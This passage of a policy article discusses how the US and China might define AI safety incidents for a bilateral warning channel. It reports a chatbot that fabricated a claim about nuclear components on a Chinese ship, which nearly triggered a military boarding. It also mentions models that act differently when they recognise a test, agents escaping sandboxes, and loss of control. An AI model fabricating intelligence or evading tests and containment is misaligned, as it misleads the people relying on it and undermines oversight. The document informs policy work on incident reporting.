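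The criminal's attack is misuse, so a strict reading of AI safety excludes it. SB 53 would cover the attack if a model carried it out largely unsupervised and the damage was great enough, but perhaps not if a hacker directed it step by step. Under the Chinese rules, the grid operator would have to report the damage whether or not the attacker had used AI.

An American official would not regard a chatbot's remarks about Taiwan or the Communist Party as an incident, even if China bans them. Chinese regulators treat such content as an anquan risk, but China's cybersecurity incident rules cover illegal content mainly when it spreads because attackers have tampered with a website or platform. A chatbot that produced it on its own would more likely face China's content regulators.

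Beijing has shown no public sign of wanting to use the channel for political content. But "a national security level" translates into Chinese as a threshold of guojia anquan, which includes political security. If the two sides wrote Bessent's phrase into the rules without explaining it, a Chinese official could cite the agreed text to object that an American company had failed to warn Beijing about such a chatbot.

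### A false report about a Chinese ship

One reported incident fits none of the four rows. Wang retells a CNN story about the US war with Iran, in which an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst found that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said he did not know about the matter.

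If the account is accurate, the AI fabricated information and people believed it. No one had attacked or misused the AI, and it had not escaped anyone's control. The error would be an AI safety incident in the strict sense, and it nearly became a national security crisis. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States would have had good reason to explain the mistake, but it would have had to reveal how its special forces use AI. A clear definition alone might therefore not have been enough to produce a warning.

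### Who decides

Wang, relying on American press reports, describes the threshold as a "serious national security threat" and gives examples that include sabotage by an out-of-control AI, weapons of mass destruction, technology leaks and attacks on critical facilities. He notes that the accord does not settle whether each government decides for itself what meets the threshold or both decide together. In his view, China fears that a definition written by one side would become a means of pressure. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had expressed a similar worry in May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as writing that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines.

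In a voluntary channel, different definitions of an incident do limited harm at first, because each government sends the warnings it chooses and the other can ignore those it considers trivial. They do more harm when one government learns of an event that the other did not report. The government that did not report it may have honestly decided that it was not an incident, but the other will probably suspect concealment.

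Definitions based on cause are also hard to apply in the first hours, when a developer may not know whether its agent malfunctioned (a safety incident) or an intruder took it over (a security incident). According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The neutral word shijian lets an official send a warning before anyone knows the cause.

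Negotiators could keep that advantage if they defined incidents by their effects. For example, they might require a warning whenever an AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, or when its operators cannot stop it. For loss of control, they could start from the definitions in the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries.

### Starting with less than a definition

Several experts think the channel can begin before the two sides agree on a threshold. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, who studies China at the institution, proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, beginning with facts that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They could discuss the Hugging Face break-in, for example, to find out whether both would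 have expected a warning. The drawback is that incidents no longer need a warning once they are public.

At the same event, Sheehan suggested technical exchanges. Engineers could compare how they test for loss of control, how they examine models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how they build sandboxes that models cannot escape. These subjects are specific enough to keep their meaning in translation. Better sandboxes would also prevent some incidents, whatever the two governments call those incidents.

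James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable model for the talks. He said standards and guidelines were more realistic because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for arms control negotiations.

Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. Her list of what a channel should cover consists of:

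- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models
- significant cyber events that involve AI
- large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure
- notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems

Only the first item depends on the meaning of anquan. The list would cover the escaped agent and the attack on the power grid, but it has no obvious place for banned political content or stolen weights. Stolen weights are the danger closest to the one Bessent raised in Beijing.
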